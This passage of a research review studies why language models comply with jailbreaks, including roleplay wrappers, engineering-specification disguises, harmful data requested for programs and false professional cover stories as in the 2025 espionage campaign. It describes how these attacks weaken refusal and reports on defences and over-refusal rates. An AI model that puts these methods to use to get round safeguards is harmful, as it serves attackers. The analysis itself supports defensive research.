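Most of the contrast remained at the request, and it was about as strong when the model complied as when it refused. Little of it remained at the start of the answer, and the least remained when the model had failed to refuse. In Llama, the contrast there had shrunk to 29% of its original length and turned well away from its original direction. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores.

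The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and in program-generated roleplay prompts. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering did not help much, since it still gave harmful answers to about 91% of the wrapped AdvBench requests.

### What else could explain the drop

For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a one-line system message telling the model to be helpful, and the wrapped prompts left it out. Gemma's format has no system message, so this difference doesn't affect its comparison, and its scores are similar to those of the other models. Chowdhury and colleagues later ran an experiment that treated the system message the same way in every prompt, and refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4% across three models. The missing message therefore can't account for most of the change in behaviour, but they did not repeat the internal measurements for Llama and Qwen under the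 same control.

The lowest refusal rates for plain requests, which come from Gemma, are also doubtful. The first experiment used a keyword filter to detect refusals, and it classified 52.7% of Gemma's answers on AdvBench as refusals. The later experiment, which used a language model as the judge and about half of the requests, found 98.8%. The filter probably missed many refusals, in which case the first experiment understated how far Gemma's refusal rate fell.

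A more basic problem is that the design itself creates part of the gap between the two positions. In these models, each token's state can draw only on earlier text. All four wrappers put the task and the output rules after the request, so those instructions can't affect the request's states.

Comparing kept and lost refusals at the same position avoids this problem. Some of the groups were tiny (under the academic wrapper, Llama still refused only four of 457 requests), but the difference remained after Chowdhury and colleagues excluded small groups and used one common reference for the rest. However, if the state at the end of the prompt mostly reflects what the model is about to do, as Zhao and colleagues found, we should expect a stronger contrast before a refusal, and finding one doesn't show that the contrast produced the refusal.

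### Editing the state before the answer

To test for causation, Chowdhury and colleagues first added the missing part of the contrast, $r - \delta$, to the states of wrapped harmful requests at one layer, at the start of the answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, this restored refusal for every request in several groups. Removing the contrast from plain requests stopped refusals for up to 96.8% of them.

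These results are best cases because the same requests were used to find the direction and to test it. Adding the missing part once would restore the average contrast, but the strongest results came from adding 1.5 to 3 times as much. Repair also failed in some cases. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 for the military one.

They then split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions that come after the request, and tried every combination. The table gives averages over three models, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

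| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The parts of the roleplay prompt raised the rate of harmful answers by 66 percentage points when combined, while their separate increases added up to about 22. A persona alone had very little effect, so these prompts don't work just by telling the model to be someone else. The exact size of the combined effect is uncertain because the judge marked about 16% of its labels as doubtful.

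Chowdhury and colleagues used steering to counteract the scenario without changing the prompt. In wrapped runs that had no persona, they steered the model towards its average state on harmful requests without a scenario. Harmful answers fell by 13 to 72 points across the four models. But the same edit raised refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In those two models, the edit increased refusal in general and did little to restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

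A narrower edit in Llama avoided that drawback. It replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15, at the start of the answer, with outputs saved from the same request without the scenario. On 258 requests under the red-team wrapper, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads had no such effect. Putting the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry only part of the scenario's effect. Most of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier stages of the research, so this is a weaker test than one on fresh requests.

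Refusal of harmless requests rose by just 0.4 points. This makes sense, because the patch for a harmless request came from a run in which Llama was also unlikely to refuse. The edit is still not a usable defence, because even before it was applied, only 14.3% of the answers to wrapped harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

These edits show that the state just before the answer affects refusal, but not that refusal fails because the harm contrast drops. The scores for Llama come from layers 24 to 31, while the most effective edits were in layers 10 to 15. In the same model, *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate only in the late layers. The late drop could result from a decision the model has already made. Chowdhury and colleagues leave open whether the three heads act through the contrast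 they measured.

### Jailbreaks that do lower the harm signal

Results from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) seem to contradict this. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, they studied 25 types of jailbreak on four older chat models, using 352 harmful requests. They built a harmfulness direction and measured how closely the model's internal state for each prompt matched it. Most of the effective jailbreaks substantially reduced the match.

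However, the size of the reduction did not predict success. Two types of prompt that hide the request among innocent writing tasks lowered the signal most but were not the most successful. A prompt that asks the model to play an evil confidant lowered it less, yet succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B. Of these prompts, it is also the most similar to the roleplay wrappers.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the internal states were measured. Ball and colleagues measured them at the tag that closes the user's instruction. Results from Arditi and Zhao link the tokens there to refusal, so what Ball and colleagues call perceived harm may partly be the refusal signal. Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. The reductions remained, but were smaller in three of the four models.

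They also found that the different types of jailbreak have something in common. For each type, they averaged the change it caused in the model's internal state, then subtracted this vector from the internal state while the model processed jailbreaks of other types that had previously worked. With every vector, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, compared with 57 to 71% for a random vector of the same size. This could be because the jailbreaks all weaken the refusal signal, even if they affect harm recognition differently.

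*HARC* supports this second point because it measured both signals for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found a different combination for each. The table lists its results with the others.

| Kind of prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal before the answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional roleplay around a visible request | Mostly kept | Weakened | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| "DAN" prompts, which assign an unrestricted persona | Kept | Weakened | *HARC* |
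| PAIR, which rewrites the request repeatedly | Pushed to the harmless side | Present | *HARC* |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Weakened | Weakened | *HARC* |
| Nonsense suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates | Kept in some cases | Weakened overall | Zhao and colleagues |
| Most effective types among 25 | Lowered, at a position linked to refusal | Not measured separately | Ball and colleagues |

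Prompts that add a persona but leave the request readable tend to preserve the model's harm recognition, while prompts that rewrite or encode the request tend to reduce it. The PAIR jailbreak is hard to explain with any simple account, because its successful prompts strongly activated the refusal direction before the answer and the model still complied.

### Training the two signals to rise together

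If a model recognises harm without refusing, one remedy is to train it so that both signals rise together. *HARC* does this with a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. For each harmful request, it penalises the model by

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the state at the end of the instruction and the harm direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is the cosine between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For harmful requests, the penalty is zero once both cosines reach the target $m$. For harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either cosine is above zero.

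The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to cover attacks in which the model detects the harm only as it writes. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its predictions for harmless ones close to the original model's.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PAIR | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
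| Success of persuasive rewrites | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Success of DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Success of CodeAttack | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The average score on five tests of general ability hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also cut the average success of the four attacks on Llama from 43% to 16%, compared with 9% for *HARC*, but it made Llama refuse 24% of the harmless XSTest requests. The main benefit of training the signals together was therefore that the model became safer without refusing many more harmless requests.

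The method barely improved resistance to CodeAttack, because it strengthens an existing harm signal and CodeAttack prompts produce very little of that signal. It should work better on roleplay, and the DeepInception result is encouraging, but the tests did not include the professional wrappers or attackers who design prompts against the defence. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

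### Whether the model mistakes its task

The models still distinguished harmful requests wrapped in roleplay prompts from harmless ones, and did so about equally well whether they refused or complied. This is evidence that the roleplay did not mislead them about whether a request was harmful. In the puzzle attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the model began its answer before it had recognised what the request was about.

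But a model's interpretation of its task also includes who is asking and in what setting, and the wrappers give false information about both. A model that took the red-team exercise to be real could recognise the harm and still treat answering as appropriate. Chowdhury and colleagues did not try to measure how the model interpreted the setting, so their results don't rule this out.

The most relevant test examined what the three heads in layer 15 respond to, using prompts that differed only in whether the scenario asked for instructions for an activity or an analysis of it. Llama refused all of the sampled requests when the scenario asked for instructions, but gave harmful answers to between 53 and 81% when it asked for an analysis, depending on the wording. Patching the heads' outputs from the instruction prompts into the analysis prompts cut harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points.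 We would expect this if the heads carried the information that the model was analysing something rather than giving instructions. However, patching between two wordings of the analysis prompt also changed the rate, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another. With only 32 requests and effects this sensitive to wording, the test can't show that the heads represent the kind of task.

For now, "weakened refusal" therefore describes these jailbreaks better than "mistaken task". A stronger test would be to train a probe to detect whether the model treats the exercise as genuine, then steer the model towards recognising that it isn't. If refusal returned while the harm signal stayed the same, the model would have been wrong about the setting. The same uncertainty applies to harmful code requests written as engineering specifications.

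When a model still recognizes the harm in a request it fails to refuse, a monitor can use that recognition to flag the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the model's internal state at the end of the instruction is closer to its states for known harmful requests or for harmless ones. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, it classified 75% of the prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

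Nobody has yet shown that such a detector works on the roleplay wrappers. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a difference between two averages, and a wrapper could shift the harmful and harmless versions by the same amount without changing that difference. Both versions might then fall on the same side of a threshold set using plain requests, and the detector would either miss the attack or flag harmless roleplay.

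## Harmful code requests written as engineering specifications

Like a roleplay prompt, a software specification changes who seems to be asking and why, but it also changes what kind of job the request appears to be. It sets out what a program has to do, and the normal response is to write the program. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept harmful requests in this form. The study also built a readout of the kind of programming task a model takes a request to be, which measures task identification more directly than the roleplay experiments did.

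### Refusal with and without the risk words

The study used 104 requests for malicious programs from RedCode-Gen, a safety test set, with 13 from each of eight families such as ransomware and spyware. Each request appeared in four versions, as a plain request or a specification, each with explicit risk words kept or removed. If the risk words were not varied separately, a drop in refusal might only mean that specifications contain fewer alarming words. The table gives the percentage of requests that each of five open models refused.

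| Model | Plain, words kept | Plain, words removed | Specification, words kept | Specification, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 66.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.15 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.04 | 41.35 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 54.81 | 8.65 | 6.73 |

Removing the risk words from plain requests lowered refusal rates by 33 to 63 percentage points. But the models still refused these reworded requests far more often than specifications that kept the risk words, so wording alone can't explain why they refused fewer specifications.

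These figures don't show how often the models wrote working malware. When Mistral received specifications without the risk words, 53 of its 104 answers were degenerate, and an automatic classifier labelled only 47 as carrying out the request. The corresponding figure for Qwen3 was 100 of 104 when the specifications kept the risk words. The specifications also differed from the plain requests in length, assigned role, technical detail and requested output, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes.

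### A task readout built from harmless prompts

To find out how the models interpreted the requests, Chen and colleagues first wrote 128 harmless programming tasks. In each one, they told the model to implement, explain, review or copy a given function. They varied the phrasing and layout to make 4,096 prompts. They saved the last layer's internal state at the last token of each prompt, and used half of the tasks to calculate an average state for each of the four instructions.

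They then assigned each new prompt to the nearest average. On tasks and phrasings not used to compute the averages, this identified the instruction 89.94 to 98.93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing.

Implementing and copying both produce code, while explaining and reviewing mostly produce prose. The difference between the two pairs gives a direction for "output code":

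$$u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar h_{\text{implement}} + \bar h_{\text{copy}}}{2} - \frac{\bar h_{\text{explain}} + \bar h_{\text{review}}}{2}$$

Each $\bar h$ is the average state for one instruction. The score for a new state $h$ is the cosine between $h$ and $u$.

Rewriting a harmful request as an engineering specification raised the score in all five models, by 0.12 to 0.49 with the risk words kept and by 0.12 to 0.51 with them removed. The score on a second direction, which separates implementing from copying, rose in some models and fell in others. All five models therefore shifted towards producing code, but they did not consistently shift towards implementing something new.

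A readout like this could be responding to the distinctive layout of specifications. Chen and colleagues checked this on 16 harmless tasks, written in three layouts and with two output instructions. Asking for code only, instead of code with an explanation, raised the score by 0.17 to 0.49. When the prompt asked for code only, switching from prose to fields on separate lines changed the score by between −0.010 and +0.025. The readout therefore depends far more on the output instruction than on the layout.

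This control also makes the result less surprising, because the rise for harmful specifications is about as large as the rise from asking for nothing but code. The output instruction could therefore account for much of it. Reading the task as coding is also correct, since the user does want code. The specification changed the model's internal reading of the task, but this measurement doesn't show that the new reading was false, so it doesn't establish spoofing. The model would be misreading the task if, for example, it took the program for legitimate company software, but the readout doesn't measure that.

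For the same reason, the readout would be a poor way to detect harmful requests. It would give a high score to any request for code without commentary, even a harmless one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the average internal states for groups of requests. Removing the risk words from plain harmful requests moved their average closer to that of harmless requests. The average for specifications without risk words was further away, even from that of harmless requests written as specifications. In Qwen3, the distance from plain harmless requests was 715 for plain harmful requests, 447 for the same requests without risk words, and 951 for the specifications.

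This is weak evidence against the idea that the models simply mistook the harmful specifications for harmless ones. Distance across the whole space reflects not only harmfulness but also topic, length and every other difference between the groups. A better test would measure harm recognition separately from refusal, as Zhao and colleagues did for other jailbreaks.

### Whether the reading causes the compliance

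Chen and colleagues next used steering to test for causation. While the model processed and answered plain requests, they added the difference in mean activations between specifications without risk words and plain requests with them. In all five models, this removed every refusal given without steering (44 to 64 per model). Between 71% and 100% of the changed answers contained code.

However, this direction differs from the "output code" readout. It captures every difference between the two sets of prompts, including that the models refused most of one set and almost none of the other. Steering along it may therefore have suppressed refusal directly, regardless of how the model interpreted the task.

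One of their controls supports this explanation for some models. They removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the difference between plain harmful and plain harmless requests. The remainder still reversed all the refusals in Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral and about 97% in Qwen3, but only 33% in Llama-3 and none in Llama-2. So in the two Llama models, most or all of the effect depended on a contrast that probably also carries the refusal signal.

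Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that this problem is general. They steered six models along directions for traits such as sycophancy and openness and measured how often a simple jailbreak then succeeded. In five of the six, the overlap between the steering direction and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in steering's effect on jailbreak success. Removing the overlapping part consistently reduced that effect. A direction built to represent one property can therefore change refusal because of another property it also contains.

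A further problem was that steering in random directions also reversed some refusals. Chen and colleagues tried eight random directions in Llama-3, each the same length as the real steering vector. Five reversed none of the 58 refusals, and the other three reversed 1, 16 and 53. Random steering reversed 42 of 63 refusals in Qwen3 and none of 64 in Llama-2.

Some of these reversals came from damage to the model. Under random steering, 38 of Qwen3's 64 answers were degenerate. Doubling the strength of the chosen direction in Qwen3 also removed every refusal, but all the answers were degenerate and none contained recognisable code. At the right strength, steering along the chosen direction mostly produces code, so it does more than random steering. But the loss of refusal alone is not good evidence that the direction represents the task.

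In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested more closely whether an instruction about output can weaken refusal. They built a direction from harmless prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format. Adding this direction to Llama-2-7B's states raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, as intended. On 400 plain harmful requests, adding the direction also raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

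This suggests that a state representing only an output format can lower refusal slightly. The specifications had a much larger effect, cutting Llama-2's refusals by 91 points, though the two studies used different requests and measures. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random directions weakened safety, so some of the 11.5% may not be due to JSON.

They suggest that steering changes the first few words of the answer, where a model normally begins a refusal, and that the model then continues the way it started. Steering did change the model's predictions most at the start of the answer. A request for only code might work similarly, since an answer that must begin with code has no obvious place for a refusal.

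Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis that they have not established that the shift towards "output code" causes the natural drop in refusal. Yet their conclusion claims causal evidence that the specification activates a code-writing mode, which overrides the model's response to harm. The experiments don't justify that claim. Steering in reverse did restore refusal in some models, but it used the same mixed direction and so has the same problems.

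Two simpler experiments would be more informative. One would add "output only code" to the plain harmful requests and measure how much the refusal rate falls. The other would remove only the "output code" component while a model processes a specification and test whether refusal returns.

### Harmful text as data for a program

A related failure happens when the programming task is coherent and the harm lies in the data it needs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, gave models unfinished programs that could not run properly until someone supplied harmful text. A program that tests a safety classifier, for instance, needs examples of unsafe writing. The researchers call it "internal safety collapse" when a model refuses a direct request for such text but produces it to complete the program.

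The researchers compared three settings to see whether the fit between the data and the task mattered. The first was a genuine test of a safety classifier. The second was a made-up task that involved no real tool, and the third was built around a question-answering model that did not need harmful text. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale.

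| Setting | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine classifier test | 97 | 98 |
| Made-up task | 43 | 94 |
| Unrelated task | 23 | 73 |

GPT-5.2 was much more likely to write harmful text when the task gave a natural reason for it, as we would expect if its interpretation of the task affected whether it refused. DeepSeek was less sensitive to the setting. The middle row doesn't compare the two models directly, because the made-up task involved an invented software library for GPT-5.2 and a table-formatting exercise for DeepSeek.

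Wu and colleagues also took 100 cases in which the method had worked and asked the model directly for the same kind of data set, without the program files and error messages. The model refused 74 of these requests. The working program therefore contributed to the model's compliance beyond giving the request a respectable reason.

This work did not measure internal states, but some models' written reasoning gives a partial view. MiMo-7B-RL, a small reasoning model, wrote that the request was harmful and that a safe answer should refuse it. It then planned a harmful answer as well, because the program needed both a safe and a harmful answer. Giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason lowered its failure rate only from 97% to 89%, and its reasoning was mostly about how to finish the task. As with roleplay, some models seem to recognise the harm and continue anyway.

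It is hard to call this a misreading of the task, because the program does need unsafe examples and the model is right about what will complete it. The model may be wrong about the purpose, since the researchers designed the task to extract those examples, but no one has measured what the models inferred about that. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that bring out the failure, so their rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. They have recorded cases in 62 models, including Claude Fable 5.

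### Restating the request before judging it

If a specification obscures what a program is for, one defence is to restate the request in plain language and judge the restatement. Chen and colleagues built a system that uses a second model to write the restatement. A judge model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main test) then reads both versions, and the system flags the request if either seems harmful. The system doesn't need access to the internal states of the model it protects.

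They tested it on 100 specification attacks and 100 harmless programming requests. They compared it with Spotlighting, which marks the input as untrusted; Erase-and-Check, which judges copies of the input with parts deleted; and WildGuard, a dedicated safety model.

| Method | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the original only | 90 | 12 |
| Judge reads the restatement only | 88 | 18 |
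| Flag if either looks harmful | 98 | 21 |
| Flag only if both look harmful | 80 | 9 |
| Spotlighting | 94 | 14 |
| Erase-and-Check | 90 | 12 |
| WildGuard | 27 | 25 |

The 98% detection rate in the table is a better figure to use than the abstract's 96.88%, which has no matching false-positive rate. The judge accounts for most of the detections, since it caught 90 attacks without any restatement. With the restatement, it caught eight more but also flagged nine more harmless requests.

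The results depended heavily on which model was the judge. With Llama-3-8B, the combined method caught only 40 of the 100 attacks but flagged no harmless requests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it caught all 100 but also flagged 49 harmless requests.

Many of the false alarms were for ordinary administrative programs, such as those that manage a network or keep a process running in the background, which can look much like malware. On two further sets of 104 harmless requests, the system flagged 19.2% of the plain ones and 17.3% of the specifications, so the specification format itself did not raise the false alarm rate. These rates are still too high for routine use. If one in 1,000 specifications were an attack, the system would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks in every 100,000 specifications, but it would also flag about 17,000 harmless requests.

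*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier defence. The model first answers the request, then a language model infers what request could have led to that answer. If the original model refuses the inferred request, the system refuses the real one. The attacker has less control over the inferred request because it comes from the model's answer and not from the attacker's wording.

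*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence, looks for information that is lost when a model simplifies a request. It extracts a structured summary of the request, rebuilds the request from that summary alone, and compares the result with the original. A large mismatch suggests that the original concealed something. A separate check judges the original directly, and the system blocks the request if it fails either check.

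On Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides requests in code, from 15.2% to 0.1%. The model wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Neither set focuses on the administrative programs that caused problems for Chen and colleagues, so the lower refusal rates may not hold for those programs.

The method was much less effective against "DAN" persona prompts, whose success rate fell only from 42.8% to 24.9%. Those prompts leave the harmful request readable, so rebuilding it exposes little that was hidden.

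Restating the instruction is also unlikely to prevent the failures Wu and colleagues studied, because the instruction is an ordinary request to finish a program. All four input defences they tested let every prompt through. A safety model that checked the answers flagged an average of 94.4% of them, but only after the language model had written the harmful text.

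## False claims about who is asking and why

Restating a request in plain language can expose a harmful purpose only if the text contains some sign of it. An attacker can avoid leaving a sign by asking for work that honest professionals also ask for and lying about the reason. The model may then identify the task correctly and still help with a crime.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded.

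The attackers built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They also lied about the purpose. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Security firms attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, so the same command can be part of a lawful test or a criminal intrusion.

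Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to attacking. In one case, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a company's data, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

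The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company notified affected organisations and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic published no conversations or measurements of internal states, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude believed the cover story, or whether the story mattered more than splitting the work into separate jobs. Anthropic says Claude carried out each job without the wider malicious context. But it also reports that Claude kept track of campaigns over several days, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. A defensive test would rarely need to sort data that way, so some instances may have had evidence that the story was false.

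By September 2026 the method had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state spies, criminals and a lone activist using such systems, some of whom relied on attack software that anyone can download. The best evidence about splitting up tasks comes from the case of an Iranian actor who built surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into harmless-looking web-development jobs. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those jobs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

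In another case, a China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how it made money was visible in any single conversation.

### A purpose that the text does not contain

A model that scans a server for a supposed security firm can understand the job from the start, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku in the puzzle attack. If it wrongly believes that the user is an authorised tester, and helps for that reason, the case counts as spoofing. The same applies if it helps because it believes a false claim that its targets are simulated. But a model could also treat the claim as uncertain, judge correctly that nearly everyone who sends such requests is honest, and decide to help. It would then have read the text correctly, even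 if this user was an attacker.

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, offer a way to make this precise. They give each task $t_i$ a probability of harmful intent:

$$\epsilon_i = \Pr(L = - \mid T = t_i)$$

Here $T$ is the task and $L$ is the intent behind it, and a minus sign marks harmful intent. Summarising an article has a low $\epsilon$, and asking how to build a weapon has a high one. Tian and Tandon estimate these values with a safety classifier and don't treat them as objective truth.

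Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send a model exactly the same message $m$. It says that the sender works for a security firm and asks the model to check a server for known flaws. Of the senders, 990 are authorised testers and 10 are attackers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sender is dishonest ($D$) and not honest ($H$):

$$P(D \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(m \mid D)\,P(D) + P(m \mid H)\,P(H)} = \frac{1 \times 0.01}{1 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} = 0.01$$

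Both groups always send this message, so reading it leaves the probability at 1%, where it started.

A probe might reveal whether a model believes a sender's claim, but it can't reveal whether the claim is true. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message claiming to be testers, and 10 of them are attackers. The model's internal state before it answers depends only on the text, so any probe gives all 1,000 messages the same score. A threshold on that score blocks either everyone or no one. Blocking a random 30% of the messages instead would stop three attackers and 297 honest testers on average. The AUROC is 0.5, and neither a better probe nor a more capable model would raise it.

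A credential is good evidence of honesty only if attackers find it hard to copy. One that is easy to copy can even count against the sender. If all 10 attackers but only half of the 990 honest testers say they work for a security firm, 10 of the 505 people who make the claim are attackers. The claim then raises the probability that a sender is an attacker from 1% to about 2%.

Sometimes the person asking doesn't know the purpose of the request either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

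### Hiding one task among others

Tian and Tandon use their probabilities mainly to study requests that combine a harmful task with harmless ones. Before seeing a request, an observer's estimate of harmful intent is $\rho$, the average over all $n$ tasks in a collection. The observer then sees a bundle $x$ of $k$ tasks and treats each as equally likely to be the one the user really wants, so the new estimate is the average over the bundle:

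$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i, \qquad r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in x} \epsilon_i$$

By their definition, the intent behind the bundle is perfectly hidden when $r(x) = \rho$, because seeing the bundle doesn't change the estimate. For example, in a collection of four tasks, two with an $\epsilon$ of 0.6 and two with an $\epsilon$ of 0, the average $\epsilon$ is 0.3. A bundle with one task of each kind has the same average.

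Bundling the two tasks is a weak way to hide harm because it fools only an observer who averages over them. A model that answers the whole request does both tasks, and the probability that at least one is harmful is still 0.6.

Their experiments also suggest that something else makes such requests work. A typical harmful request would need a bundle of about ten tasks to reach the reference average they chose, but adding a single harmless task raised the success rate of 100 harmful requests against Qwen3-4B from 3% to 86%. Part of the rise comes from counting a bundled request as successful if any of 20 attempts worked, while the plain request got only one attempt. The answers also did very little of the harmful task, scoring 0.09 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

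In the espionage campaign, the attackers instead spread one harmful project over many requests, so that each step could have a low $\epsilon$ by itself.

### Requests that look ordinary

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how well harmful requests get past safeguards when they resemble normal ones. The tests used 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A second copy of each model filtered requests by scoring how likely they were to seek harmful output.

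Xu and colleagues first tried eight existing jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. On average, the filters let through only 2% of CodeAttack prompts, which have an obviously strange format, but 75% of prompts that read like questions about history. They then tested their own method, which surrounds the request with realistic detail. Its two versions drew answers that a judge model labelled unsafe 95% and 91% of the time. With the filters in place, the rates were 91% and 82%.

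These rates probably overstate the practical harm, because the judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the added detail or the resemblance to normal requests made the method work.

The text of these requests differed from that of honest ones in ways the original filters had missed. Xu and colleagues found that only 8 to 25% of the same attacks got through when they described the method's typical patterns to two of the filter models. They didn't measure how many honest requests the improved filters would block.

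Separately, they asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven everyday questions that people could ask for good or bad reasons. They told respondents that refusing could let down honest users and that answering could help malicious ones. The table gives percentages.

| Request | Answer | Neutral or unsure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
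| Common scams, to check whether parents were victims | 53.7 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| How a burglar in the news did it | 47.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| How scammers get personal data, to protect one's own | 56.9 | 28.4 | 14.7 |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| Pornographic sites a child might visit, to block them | 9.5 | 17.9 | 72.6 |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6 | 21.1 | 66.3 |

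People sometimes preferred a refusal even when the user had a good reason for asking. For example, 73% preferred that the model refuse a parent who wanted to block pornographic sites. About two-thirds of respondents said a model had refused them something they considered legitimate, though this doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

### Verified access and its costs

If a provider can't tell honest users from attackers by the text of their messages, it needs other evidence or an answer that is safe to give to both. The next table returns to the 1,000 identical messages, again with invented numbers. In this example, one in ten honest testers can't get verified, and one attacker uses a stolen account.

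| Rule | Attackers stopped, of 10 | Honest testers blocked, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the message | 10 | 990 |
| Answer the message | 0 | 0 |
| Answer verified users only | 9 | 99 |
| Block accounts that probe dozens of unrelated organisations | 5 | 2 |

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what its models do towards checking who gets their most sensitive abilities. In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on a known software flaw. By default, the system flags the request or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a program is affected. A verified user gets the attack code and a vulnerable server to try it on.

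Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to individuals, and a decision is normally due in two days. The middle tier covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users. Its reviews are taking longer than the two-week target. The highest tier covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. No tier allows extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

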